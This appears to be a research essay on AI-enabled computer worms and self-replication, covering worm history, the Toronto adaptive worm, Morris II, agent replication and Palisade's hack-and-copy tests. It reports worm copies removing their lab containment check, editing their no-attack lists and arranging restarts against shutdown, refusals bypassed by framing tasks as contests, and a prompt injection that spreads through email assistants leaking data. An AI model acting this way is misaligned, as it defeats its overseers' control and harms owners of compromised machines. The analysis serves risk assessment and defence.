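None of these designs increases *N*. A faster worm doesn't necessarily infect more machines. Slammer spread much faster than Code Red but infected perhaps a fifth as many machines, because its designer had chosen a flaw in less common software.

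A worm with more ways in can reach more machines. Nimda, released in September 2001, had at least five. It exploited a flaw in web servers, mailed itself to addresses it found, copied itself to shared folders, infected people who visited compromised websites and used back doors that earlier worms had left. NotPetya could infect even patched computers, because it used a freely available tool called Mimikatz to read passwords from one machine's memory and then logged in to others with them. But both worms could use only the methods their creators had chosen before release. Once defenders knew those methods, each patch and each changed password removed machines from *N*, and the worms had no way to add any. An AI system that devised new attacks as it spread would not have this limit.

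### Why major worms became rare

Of the 17 major worms that Halstead and Righetti examined, 13 appeared between 1999 and 2004 and only four from 2005 to 2023. Nine of those 13 were email worms, and email filtering did a lot to end them. Microsoft introduced a new filter in 2003 and said in 2004 that it was stopping more than 90 per cent of spam. A filter that stopped nine out of ten copies of a worm would cut *b* by a factor of ten, but a filter that works against spam may not work as well against worms. Staniford and colleagues had noted that filters looking for known malware are ineffective in the first minutes or hours of an outbreak.

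Patching improved at about the same time. Microsoft began releasing patches on a regular schedule in 2003, explicitly in response to worms, and in 2004 made automatic updates the default in Windows XP. Halstead and Righetti report that this raised the share of users with up-to-date systems from 5 per cent to 90 per cent. If so, the share of machines vulnerable to a worm exploiting a flaw for which a patch was available fell from 95 per cent to 10 per cent.

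How much this helps depends on the worm. A tenfold cut would lower an *R* of 5 to about 0.5, and the worm would die out. Slammer would still have spread. If each infected machine had gone uncleaned for a day, Slammer's *R* would have been around 6,000, and the same cut would have left it at 600. But it would have run out of vulnerable machines after infecting about 7,500. Automatic updates can't fix a flaw until the vendor writes a patch.

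Other changes made exploits harder to write. Rohlf mentions address space layout randomization, which loads parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory. An exploit that relies on a fixed address then tends to crash the program instead of taking control of it. EternalBlue, the NSA exploit used in WannaCry and NotPetya, was enough by itself to give an attacker complete control of a Windows machine. Halstead and Righetti think an attacker would now probably have to chain three or four exploits for the same result. The internet's machines have also become less alike, as Rohlf notes, so any one flaw tends to affect a smaller share of them.

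Rohlf's first reason is that spies and criminals had better uses for strong exploits than noisy worms. The NSA, for example, secretly used EternalBlue for at least five years. Halstead and Righetti found that brokers who resell exploits to governments pay between $1 million and $7 million for an elite exploit. One broker's top price rose from $3 million in 2019 to $7 million, which suggests that such exploits are getting harder to find, though criminals can also earn more from them than before.

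Halstead and Righetti attribute the decline mainly to better security, while Rohlf gives more weight to attackers' preferences. The difference matters for AI because better security hinders anyone who wants to release a worm, whereas a preference for stealth protects people only as long as everyone with a strong exploit shares it. Microsoft's changes of 2003 and 2004 came just before the drop, which supports the security explanation. Studies of programming effort also support it, though less clearly. Halstead and Righetti cite an estimate that ILOVEYOU took two weeks of one person's work and Sasser, a 2004 worm, took two months. In the same study, the average for all malware rose from about one month of work in 2000 to about ten in 2018. Some of that increase may reflect extra features that malware writers wanted, and no one has worked out how much each cause contributed.

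### Elite exploits and the leak of 2017

Halstead and Righetti argue that elite exploits are now the main bottleneck for worms that damage data. They think developing one is harder than everything else involved in building such a worm. NSA analysts reportedly spent nearly a year on EternalBlue, while a ransomware payload like WannaCry's now sells for about $1,000.

Their best evidence is the leak of the NSA's tools, which they treat as a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that lets them compare before and after. Their dataset contains no major worm between Conficker in 2008 and the leak. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, one of the tools, on 14 April 2017. WannaCry followed after four weeks and NotPetya after ten and a half. A third worm, EternalRocks, appeared about a month after the leak and used seven of the stolen tools. It had no destructive payload,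 and its author shut it down within weeks, after press coverage began.

WannaCry's history fits the theory best. On 9 February 2017, two months before the leak, researchers found an early version that had no way of spreading. North Korea's hackers apparently already had the ransomware and lacked only an exploit to turn it into a worm.

It is less clear whether the leak made a difference to NotPetya. The Russian group behind it began work in December 2016 and may have had the NSA's exploits by February, before they were published in April. Halstead and Righetti offer two explanations for why the leak mattered. Russia and North Korea may have been unable to develop elite exploits themselves, or they may have had some and kept them for spying. In the second case, the leak gave them an exploit they could use up with little loss, since it was public and Microsoft had already released a patch.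 Halstead and Righetti don't choose between these explanations, but they think Russia could probably have made its own exploits and North Korea probably couldn't. Strong exploits were scarce under both explanations, but only under the first was lack of skill the obstacle.

Later years give some support to the second explanation. Halstead and Righetti used an AI model to analyze a Google database and found about four elite exploits that attackers had used between 2020 and 2024, and about five more in 2025. The analysis is preliminary and hasn't been independently checked. The exploits' developers included the United States and its allies, as well as companies that sell spyware to governments. None of these exploits led to a worm like WannaCry. An elite exploit held by a spy agency evidently doesn't produce a major worm, and 2017 was different because anyone could download one.

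Yet no individual hacker is known to have turned the leaked exploits into anything as destructive as WannaCry, although individual hackers far outnumber state teams. These hackers had only a few months before most systems had the patch. Even North Korea's programmers made numerous errors in WannaCry. Building the rest of a worm must therefore take considerable skill too, and Halstead and Righetti's survey also suggests this. They asked four security experts and 13 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, how likely various attackers were to manage each part of the work within a year. The table gives each group's median answers.

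| Attacker | Elite exploit: experts | Elite exploit: superforecasters | Rest of the worm: experts | Rest of the worm: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One professional hacker | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 7% |
| Ten experienced hackers | 1% | 25% | 5% | 50% |
| A state team of about 100 | 27% | 70% | 55% | 95% |

The sample is tiny, and all the respondents had received a short version of Halstead and Righetti's own argument beforehand. Even so, the answers suggest that free elite exploits would mainly help organized groups and that a lone hacker would usually still fail. That might not hold if the exploits came from an AI model, because a model good enough to write them could probably also help with the rest of the worm.

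We can't tell from a single leak how often cheap exploits would lead to worms. Along with EternalBlue, the Shadow Brokers released DoublePulsar, a back door that WannaCry used to install its ransomware. Attackers therefore got a set of working tools, and we can't separate the effect of the exploit from that of the rest. The flaw was also exceptional because it was in a file-sharing system found on almost every Windows computer. The leak does show that at least one government was ready to release a destructive worm within weeks of getting the means to do so.

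Major worms have spread without an elite exploit. Only five of the 17 worms in the dataset used one, and ILOVEYOU was not among them. Filters now stop most worms that spread by email, as ILOVEYOU did, but Halstead and Righetti's reviewers suggested other routes, such as combining many weaker exploits in one worm or infecting people through popular websites. Shai-Hulud also spread without an elite exploit.

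Past worms were limited partly by their own design, because each had a fixed set of ways in, and partly by defences that companies built in response to earlier worms. There were few major outbreaks after 2005, in a period when those defences covered the easiest routes and strong exploits were too scarce and valuable to use up on a worm. AI could end that scarcity. Halstead and Righetti asked experts and superforecasters when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months. The median answer was 2031 among experts and 2029 among superforecasters. Both answers predate Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti now consider them conservative. They say it is hard to rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos, without safeguards, would already be enough. Defenders could use the same models to find and repair flaws first,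 but a repair lowers *N* only once people install it, and Microsoft's patch had been out for two months when WannaCry struck in 2017.

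## What changes when a worm can plan its own attacks

Past worms could break in only by methods their authors had built into them. Malware changed over the years, but people made almost all of the changes. In June 2026, researchers described a worm, driven by a small AI model, that could examine an unfamiliar machine, work out an attack on it and copy itself there. Past outbreaks ended partly because defenders knew what they had to fix, which is less true of a worm that can plan its own attacks.

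### How malware changed before AI

Early antivirus programs recognized a virus by its signature, a piece of code that appears in every copy. Virus writers responded with viruses that disguised or rewrote their code each time they copied themselves, so that no two copies looked alike, though they all still did the same things. *Darwin Inside the Machines*, a 2008 paper by Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (published 2011), calls this "cryptic variation" and contrasts it with functional variation, where a copy can do something its parent could not, such as use a new exploit. A disguise works against a scanner that looks for particular code, but a security program that looks for suspicious behaviour can stop all the disguised copies with one rule.

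Malware gained new abilities only when a person wrote them. Attackers created more than 700,000 malicious programs in 2007, and as far as Iliopoulos and colleagues knew, people wrote all of them. The people behind the Storm Worm, for example, regularly changed which Windows functions it called so that security products would not recognize the pattern of calls.

Biological viruses acquire new abilities through mutation and natural selection, without a designer. This process requires copying, selection and useful variation. Computer viruses already had the first two, since they copied themselves and antivirus software removed the ones it could recognize. They lacked useful variation because a random change to an ordinary program usually breaks it. Iliopoulos and colleagues say that programs in x86, the machine language of most PCs, tolerate changes to only a fraction of 1 per cent of their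 code, and that evolution works well when between 10 and 40 per cent of random changes do no harm. Harmless changes can then build up until some combination is useful.

New variants sometimes arose by accident. A bug in Microsoft Word corrupted macro viruses, which live in documents, and produced thousands of variants. A damaged virus could still spread if the one command that copied it was intact. Random damage to a virus called CIH hid it from most scanners. These accidents mostly made viruses harder to recognize. Iliopoulos and colleagues knew of no malware designed to change its function from one generation to the next.

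They thought malware could avoid the problem by borrowing working code from other programs instead of randomly altering its own. They did not build such malware, and the few earlier attempts at self-evolving viruses had failed. *Taking the redpill* (2011), a paper on artificial evolution in x86 programs, also describes it as plausible that malware could evolve new ways of spreading, because virus scanners put it under constant selection.

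Malware that uses a language model can develop new attacks without relying on a lucky mutation or a human update. The model can use the information it collects about a machine to identify a possible weakness and write code to exploit it.

### The Toronto worm

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested whether a freely available model could plan a worm's attacks. Their worm, the prototype from Nicolas Papernot's group at the University of Toronto, uses an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single high-end GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models. The team did not retrain the model, and they withheld its name and parts of the worm's design to avoid helping criminals.

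The harness divides an attack into phases: finding machines, breaking into one, gaining administrator rights and launching a new copy of the worm. In each phase, the model proposes a plan, checks it against what has already failed, acts, summarizes the result and decides whether to continue or try another idea. The harness also looks up published information about known flaws. Copies share what they find, including passwords, and avoid attacking the same machine at the same time.

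Models of this size had seemed too weak for such work in earlier evaluations. Guan and colleagues argue that the models could already reason well enough and mostly lacked technical knowledge, which a good harness can supply. If so, tests that give a small model only a simple harness underestimate what an attacker could do with the model.

The team built an isolated network of 33 virtual Linux and Windows machines, including simulated household and office devices, and planted at least one weakness in each. Some weaknesses were documented software flaws, including the one EternalBlue exploits. Others were mistakes, such as default passwords or badly written web forms, for which no ready-made exploit exists. In each of 15 runs, the team started one copy on one machine, gave it no information about the network and let it run for seven days without human help.

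| Stage | Hosts per run, on average | Share of the previous stage | Share of all 33 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the planted flaw | 31.3 | 95% | 95% |
| Gained administrator control | 23.1 | 73.8% | 70% |
| Launched a working copy | 20.4 | 88% | 61.8% |

Guan and colleagues write that the worm exploited 73.8 per cent of the network, but by their own counts it took control of 23.1 of 33 hosts, or 70 per cent. The higher figure is the share of identified flaws that the worm exploited (23.1 of 31.3). The mistake is small, and their other headline figure, 61.8 per cent of the network, is correct.

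The worm's copies also copied themselves. The average run reached 5.1 generations, and two runs reached seven. The team checked the machines separately for running copies and signs that the worm had taken control, rather than relying on the worm's own logs, which it could have altered.

Individual attempts often failed. The worm identified the right flaw in 82 per cent of attempts and gained control in 44 per cent. In two-thirds of the failed exploits, it had found the flaw and chosen a suitable technique but then wrote faulty code or misused a tool. In his newsletter, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, multiplies the success rates of the steps and gets about 37 per cent for a complete attack (Clark, in *Import AI 467*).

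The worm made up for its failures by trying again, often from a different machine. If each attempt had an independent 37 per cent chance of success, three attempts per host would take about 75 per cent of the hosts. In a week the worm took 62 per cent, so some machines must have resisted it repeatedly. Retrying helps when an attempt fails by chance, but much less when the model lacks a skill that the target requires. The worm had particular trouble with web applications and Windows systems.

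Three of the 33 hosts had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended. The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on these hosts. The team had put published material about the flaws, including exploit instructions, where the harness could look it up, so the worm did not discover the flaws or invent the attacks itself. The result shows that a worm can use new information without retraining. That ability alone is a problem for defenders, because attackers usually have instructions for a new flaw long before everyone has installed the patch.

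The worm did several things that surprised its makers and that its instructions did not call for. The makers had included a check to keep copies from running outside the laboratory, and on some systems a fault in the check stopped new copies from starting. Several times, the parent copy read the error message, found the check in the new copy's code and removed it. Other copies edited a list of machines that they were not allowed to attack. In two runs, a copy arranged to be restarted automatically if anyone shut it down. The outer containment held because it ran on the host computers, which the worm could not reach.

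The team excluded one run from the results because they had accidentally left the network's administrator passwords in the worm's files. The copies found the passwords, shared them and spread rapidly. After 80 hours, the team shut down every copy except one, which they had overlooked. It still had the passwords and spread through the network a second time.

### How much the experiment shows

The infection rates cannot be applied to a real company. Guan and colleagues planted a flaw on every machine, installed no antivirus or other active defences and let every machine contact every other. They also started the worm inside the network, so it never had to break in from the internet. The experiment did not test whether the worm could find the few weak machines among many strong ones, as it would have to on a real network.

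Guan and colleagues deliberately built the worm without concealment to limit the risk of misuse. It left consistent traces that a monitoring system could look for, such as unusual connections and the same stolen passwords turning up on machine after machine. The researchers point out that an attacker could ask the same model to plan ways of avoiding detection, but they did not test how well it would do.

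People had also done much of the difficult engineering in advance. The model kept making errors when it tried to install its own software, so the team wrote tools that handled most of the copying. With these tools, 88 per cent of copying attempts succeeded. In the main runs, the worm also got its computing power from a shared pool of GPUs outside the test network. In a separate test, the worm started with administrator rights on a captured GPU machine and successfully set up its own model there in 22 of 32 attempts.

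The worm took about five days to reach half of the network because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. It spread at a roughly constant rate at first, whereas outbreaks normally grow exponentially at first. This was probably because each run's share of the GPU pool could handle only about ten requests at a time, so extra copies of the worm added little computation. A worm that captured many GPUs might accelerate, but Guan and colleagues warn that one starting from a single GPU could be slower than theirs.

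Their best argument for taking the result seriously anyway is that most real break-ins use known flaws, unpatched systems and configuration mistakes, the same weaknesses the worm exploited. An attacker therefore doesn't need a model that can discover new flaws. The history of worms supports this, since Microsoft had patched the flaw behind WannaCry and NotPetya before either worm appeared.

They also argue that no AI company could stop such a worm, because it runs a downloaded model on hijacked machines. Refusals and account bans, which limit attackers who rely on commercial models, would have no effect. Once the worm is running, attacking another victim costs the attacker nothing. In an AFP interview published in The Standard, Papernot gives the examples of a corner coffee shop and a rarely used laptop in a basement. Human attackers seldom bother with such targets, but a worm could use them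 to attack more valuable ones.

Guan and colleagues expect the coding errors to become rarer as small models improve. That seems reasonable, since many failures came from faulty code and few from bad plans. They go further and say that the missing defences and the lack of stealth do not limit the threat. The experiment shows that planning, copying and the use of stolen hardware can work together, but not whether the combination could keep going on a network where someone is trying to stop it. Whether a worm causes an outbreak depends on that. In a Q&A about the paper, Guan and colleagues themselves say that even a basic division of a network into separate parts would substantially limit the worm's reach.

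### Reach and entry

A simple example shows how planning could turn a failed worm into an outbreak. Suppose that each infected machine can try 40 others before someone cleans it, and that the worm can enter 2 per cent of them. The reproduction number *R*, the average number of new infections per infected machine, is then

40 × 0.02 = 0.8.

This is below 1, so the outbreak dies out, on average after about five infections in total.

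If planning its attacks lets the worm enter 20 per cent of the machines it tries, *R* rises to 40 × 0.20 = 8. One infection leads to eight, then 64, then 512, and so on until the worm begins to run out of new machines.

Defenders could stop the original worm by patching the one flaw it uses. Against the planning worm, the same patch would at best reduce entry from 20 to 18 per cent, which leaves *R* at 7.2. They would have to fix many kinds of weakness or keep infected machines away from most of the others. If they divide the network so that each infected machine can try only 20 others, and also cut entry to 4 per cent, *R* falls back to

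20 × 0.04 = 0.8.

Neither measure would be enough alone. Halving the reach leaves *R* at 4, and cutting entry to 4 per cent leaves it at 1.6.

The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody has measured what share of machines on ordinary networks a planning worm could enter. The Toronto figures don't show this because every host had a planted flaw. The example also ignores the time planning takes. A worm that spends hours analysing each target tries fewer of them before someone cleans the machine it runs on. If planning raised entry to 20 per cent but cut the number of attempts from 40 to four, *R* would be 0.8 again. The Toronto worm's slowness could therefore matter as much as its ability to break in, at least where defenders find infections quickly. On devices that nobody cleans, slowness would reduce *R* much less.

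### Planning and evolution

The Toronto worm could plan, but the experiment did not test whether it could evolve. Every copy started with the same model and harness. Copies learned about the network and passed on passwords and lists of remaining targets. The team did not tell the worm to improve its own code, and they did not test whether later generations were more skilled than earlier ones. When copies did edit their code, they were solving an immediate problem.

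A planning worm is limited by its model and harness, and researchers can measure those limits in a laboratory. The measurements would become less reliable if the worm evolved. If copies changed their own instructions and passed the changes on, the changes that helped them spread would become more common. The worm could then become better at spreading than the version its author released, without anyone having chosen or tested the improvements.

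The obstacle that Iliopoulos and colleagues found in machine code would be less serious here, because a model can usually still follow an instruction after its wording changes, while a program may crash if a single byte is wrong. The changes also need not be random, since a model can read a record of its failures and suggest a fix.

Time is a greater obstacle. Iliopoulos and colleagues mention an experiment in which *E. coli* took about 31,500 generations to evolve a complex new ability. They expected computer viruses to go through that many generations in weeks. At 5.1 generations a week, the Toronto worm would need almost 120 years. It might have produced more generations on a larger network, where its targets would have lasted longer. Even so, a worm this slow could evolve quickly only if each generation made large, well-chosen improvements.

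Anthropic's October 2026 research suggests that such improvements are possible for at least part of the task. In a simulation of evolution, each copy left notes for its descendants about what had worked and what had failed. According to the Russian article *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), the model Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 45 per cent of attempts in the first generation and 84 per cent in later ones. Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* describes 84 per cent as the highest rate the later copies reached.

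Anthropic's experiments left out the hacking step or made it easy, so the copies were probably getting better at setting up a model on an unfamiliar device. It is unclear whether notes would help as much with breaking in. Passing on notes is also closer to teaching than to natural selection, since the copies deliberately record what they learned. It could still produce rapid gains without changing the model's weights. Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois cautioned in an AFP report that nobody had independently verified Anthropic's work.

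### Malware that already uses language models

Some malware already queries a language model while it runs. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that attackers were using malware that could change its behaviour partway through real operations. The first families Google identified were PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, according to HotHardware's *Google Flags AI Malware Surge As Hackers Use LLMs To Mutate Code*. Larsen, a member of the Google team, writes in *AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* that the Russian hacking group APT28 used PROMPTSTEAL in live operations.

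PROMPTFLUX, which was still experimental, used Google's Gemini model to try to modify itself and avoid detection. It is closer to the self-disguising viruses of the 1990s than to the Toronto worm, because rewriting its code does not give it a new way into other machines.

SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (February 2026) describes other malware that asked Gemini for code to carry out particular tasks during an attack. But malware that connects to an AI company is not always using a model to plan. Decipher's *Google* (2025) explains that a back door called SesameOp used an OpenAI service only to collect its operators' commands. Malware that depends on a commercial service also has a weakness that the Toronto worm avoids, because the company can close the account.

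The most capable systems in real attacks have been agents that people run from their own computers. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state group. Anthropic's Claude Code tool did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and Guan and colleagues note that people stepped in at only four to six points in each campaign.

A year later, Google reported attacks that needed even less human help. It had found a system called exploit_agent on a server. The system used several language models to compare the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, look for the flaw that the patch repaired, write an exploit and launch it. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that Google had not previously seen attackers automate this work "without a human in the loop". The case supports Guan and colleagues'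 warning about newly disclosed flaws, because the system used the patches to locate the flaws.

However, AI-written exploits often do not work. After two flaws in the programming language PHP became public in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online that failed, but defenders still had to check them. Google also found that current agents leave more traces than careful human attackers do, though it expects them to become stealthier and need less supervision.

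None of these programs is known to have spread from victim to victim by itself. The exploit_agent system attacked from a server that its operator controlled, and nothing in Google's findings suggests that it installed copies of itself on the websites it broke into. The npm worm of February 2026, which tampered with AI coding assistants, did spread by itself, but it used the assistants to collect files and ordinary code to publish its copies.

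Researchers have also built worms that spread through AI applications. The Hacker News (2026) describes Morris II, a piece of text that made AI email assistants pass it on to other assistants, and ClawWorm, which spread between AI agents by altering their settings. Both attack the AI system itself rather than using it to break into other kinds of machine. So far, only laboratory tests have combined planning with self-copying across a network. When Anthropic published its own tests in October 2026, it said it had not yet seen a full rogue replicator. For now, Chandrasekaran sees a larger threat in people who use AI to improve their own hacking.

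## What an AI system has to copy in order to replicate

A worm needs a model to plan its own attacks, and that model is far larger than anything earlier worms had to copy. Slammer consisted of 376 bytes of code and ran on any computer with the flaw it exploited. The weights of a large language model can take up a terabyte and need chips that few computers have. The comparison with malware most clearly overstates the danger on this point, although some AI replicators avoid the problem by not copying weights.

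### From one packet to a terabyte

The size of a model's weights depends on how many parameters (individual numbers) it has and how much space each one takes. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, a model with 500 billion parameters takes up

500 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes = 10¹² bytes,

which is one terabyte.

An infected machine with a 100-megabit-per-second connection can send 12.5 million bytes per second. Moore and colleagues used this speed to work out how fast a copy of the Slammer worm could spread. The worm fitted into a 404-byte packet, which took about 0.03 milliseconds to send, so one machine could in principle send more than 30,000 copies per second. At the same speed, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, which takes up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, would take 72 minutes to send. A terabyte would take just over 22 hours.

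If each copy sends itself to one machine at a time, the number of copies can't double in less time than one transfer takes. Slammer reached 75,000 machines in minutes, after about 16 doublings. At 100 megabits per second, the same number of doublings would take a 27-billion-parameter model about 19 hours and a terabyte-sized model 15 days, even if every break-in succeeded immediately.

These times are often much shorter between data centres, where a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer a terabyte in about 13 minutes. A new host can also download an open-weight model from a public site such as Hugging Face, so the attacking copy doesn't have to send it, but a company's unreleased model would first have to get its weights out of the company's systems.

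Hardware is a tighter limit than transfer time. For an ordinary worm, the number of possible victims, *N*, is the number of machines with the right flaw. For a model that copies its weights, *N* includes only those that also have enough GPU memory. If, hypothetically, one vulnerable machine in 1,000 qualified, *N* would be 1,000 times smaller, and the reproduction number *R* of a worm that searched at random would fall too. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, say only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs. They think the main bottleneck is probably finding such servers that a current open-weight model could reach and break into.

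A worm could also run its model on a few GPU servers and use them to direct ordinary machines, much as Guan and colleagues' worm relied on a shared pool of GPUs in its main runs. Such a worm could take over almost any vulnerable computer, but shutting down the servers would stop it.

### Four kinds of AI replicator

AI replicators differ in how much they copy and how much they leave for someone else to run. The table compares four kinds with Slammer. Its size range for smaller open-weight models runs from a 9-billion-parameter model, compressed to four bits per parameter, to the largest model Air and colleagues tested.

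| Replicator | What it copies | Time at 100 Mbps | What it depends on | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 404 bytes | 0.03 milliseconds | Machines with one flaw | Owners of the machines |
| Large model | About 1 TB of weights, plus a harness | 22 hours | At least 13 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each | Whoever owns or rents out the hardware |
| Smaller open-weight model | 4.5 to 119 GB of weights, plus a harness | 6 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes | One or two GPUs; household devices for the smallest | Only the owner of each machine |
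| Text-file agent | About 50 KB of text | 4 milliseconds | A server, and a model that runs elsewhere | The model's provider or the hosting company |
| Self-copying prompt | Less than 1 KB of text | Less than 0.1 milliseconds | AI applications that read and answer messages automatically | The application's developer or the model's provider |

The Slammer worm was tiny and didn't depend on any company's service, but it couldn't plan. An AI replicator that plans has to either copy its model to each new machine or rely on a model that someone else runs and can switch off. Copying the model slows the replicator down and rules out most machines, and the models that would make the most capable replicators are the hardest to copy.

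A large model's size makes it slow to copy, so a worm-like epidemic is unlikely, but size doesn't limit what a single escaped copy could do. WannaCry did its damage by infecting a great many machines, each of which it could harm in only one way. A very capable model might do serious harm from a handful of data centres without causing an outbreak.

### Agents and prompts that leave the model behind

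*Personality Self-Replicators* explains how an agent could copy itself without copying any model weights, using the example of OpenClaw, a free framework for running AI agents that became popular in early 2026. About 50 KB of text, containing the agent's personality and instructions, distinguishes one OpenClaw agent from another, and anyone can download the rest of the software. In the paper, a user tells her agent to copy itself to a cloud hosting service. The agent uses her account to rent a server, installs OpenClaw there, copies its text files across and starts the new agent. Current models can do each of these steps.

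The text files are smaller than the 60 KB Nimda worm, yet the new agent can be as capable as the best model it can reach over the internet. However, it stops working if the provider closes its account and it can't find another model. As open-weight models improve, more companies will be able to offer one that is good enough. The agent could also switch to a copy of an open-weight model on hijacked hardware, but it would then face the same hardware limits as any other replicator that needs its own model.

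A self-copying prompt is even smaller. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) describes one called Morris II, which spreads between AI email assistants. To answer a new message, each assistant in the test picked the most relevant emails from a database of past ones and gave them to a language model as background. The attack works because the model can treat this background text as instructions.

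The attacker sends an email containing the prompt, and the victim's assistant stores it. Later, someone else writes to the victim. If the assistant picks out the attacker's email as relevant, it follows the instructions in that email. It copies the prompt into its reply and adds private details, such as phone numbers, from the victim's other emails. The other person's assistant then stores the reply, and the process can begin again without anyone clicking on anything.

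Cohen and colleagues tested the prompt on GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, using 50 real emails from one author's account. How well it spread depended on how many old emails the assistant gave the model. With 5 to 15 emails, Gemini copied the prompt and leaked data every time, but the assistant retrieved the malicious email for only 5 to 10 per cent of incoming messages. With 35 or more, the assistant retrieved it at least 65 per cent of the time, but Gemini copied it and leaked data in at most 30 per cent of cases. The prompt spread best between these two ranges, reaching a new assistant once in every two to five emails.

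A later version of the study used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant in one configuration. Suppose an infected assistant sends 20 replies before someone cleans it. *R* would be 20 × 0.2 = 4 if every recipient had a vulnerable assistant, but if only one in ten did, *R* would be 0.4 and the outbreak would die out. Cohen and colleagues ran their tests on an application they had written, partly to avoid releasing a real worm, so their results don't show how many real assistants are vulnerable.

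A prompt is also limited to what the application permits. An email assistant can leak messages and send spam, but it can't break into a server unless someone has given it tools for that. Developers can slow the spread by requiring users to approve replies, or stop this version by no longer feeding stored emails to the model. Cohen and colleagues expected more serious harm once companies built such assistants into operating systems and cars.

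### Palisade's experiment

Earlier tests of models that copy their weights did not include breaking into the target machine. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* that 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves, but those systems already had access to the machine they copied to. Air and colleagues at Palisade Research combined hacking and copying in a single test.

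The agent ran in one container, an isolated environment that behaves like a separate computer, and a web application with one planted flaw ran in another. The agent received a single prompt to exploit the application, find a username and password for the server and set up a working copy there. It had to find the flaw and choose a method itself. With open-weight models, the agent that broke in started a second one to do the copying, because the text from both steps would not have fit in one agent's context window. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests.

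The table shows results for six of the models, leaving out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Weights it copied | Runs | Gained full control | Made a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 47 | 30 (64%) | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 25 | 9 (36%) | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 31 | 25 (81%) | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 48 | 28 (58%) | 16 (33%) |
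| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 36 | 36 (100%) | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 36 | 35 (97%) | 29 (81%) |

Claude Opus 4.6's 81 per cent success rate attracted the most attention, but it was for installing a Qwen model, not Opus itself. Air and colleagues gave Opus the Qwen model because it had no access to the servers that hold its own weights. A chain that began with Opus would therefore continue with Qwen, which succeeded much less often. The result shows that a strong model could start an outbreak of a smaller one without copying its own weights.

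Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs but produced only two working copies. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, failed only six times after gaining control. Installing a model on a suitable server is therefore no longer much of an obstacle for the best systems. Size was still a problem for the open-weight models. When they failed after starting the second agent, it was usually because the transfer took too long or the agent ran out of context.

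The rates would be lower with refusals included. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, so it made a copy in 7 per cent of all attempts. But refusals offer little protection against someone who wants to release a worm. Air and colleagues often got past them by describing the task as a hacking contest or a safety test, and anyone can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing.

In another test, Qwen3.6-27B started on a rented server in Canada and copied itself to servers in the United States, Finland and India, exploiting a different flaw each time. Each copy launched the next attack without human help. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. At 16 bits per parameter, copying the weights once at 100 megabits per second would have taken more than 54 minutes, so the connections were probably faster.

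The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a public simulator that shows what such chains could do in the worst case. If every attempt worked, each copy made another every 54 minutes, and targets never ran out, one copy would become more than 8,000 in 12 hours. If only a third of attempts worked, as in Qwen3.6-27B's main tests, and failed attempts took as long as successful ones, there would be about 40 copies after 12 hours but still about four million after two days. A low success rate slows exponential growth but doesn't stop it, so the supply of suitable machines and the speed of clean-up matter more.

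Palisade's test didn't measure that supply, because Air and colleagues provided servers with GPUs and gave the agent their addresses. They also made the break-ins easy. The targets had no firewalls or intrusion detection, and each web application stored a password for the whole server, which real applications rarely do.

Outside experts mostly accepted the result but doubted it would carry over to real networks. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, thought it was probably the first demonstration of its kind, but compared the test environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He said a skilled attacker would not want to make the noise of sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine. In Live Science, Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School called the system "a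 worm with a planner attached" and thought the rapid improvement was the new part. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence said a model as powerful as Claude Mythos currently needs too many resources to replicate itself.

O'Reilly's point about noise is strong for an ordinary office network but weaker for the machines a model would need. Companies that own GPU servers often move large models between them, as Air and colleagues point out, so a 100-gigabyte transfer might not look unusual there. The agents also varied their methods, which would make them harder to recognize by a single traffic pattern.

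### RepliBench

RepliBench, published by Black and colleagues in April 2025, tests the skills needed for replication separately, in 20 families of tasks. In the original tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent on 15 of them, counting a task as passed if at least one of ten attempts succeeded.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 task families. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud company and passing the identity checks that banks require. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The best models did well at getting money and computing power, but worse at copying themselves onto new computers and staying there.

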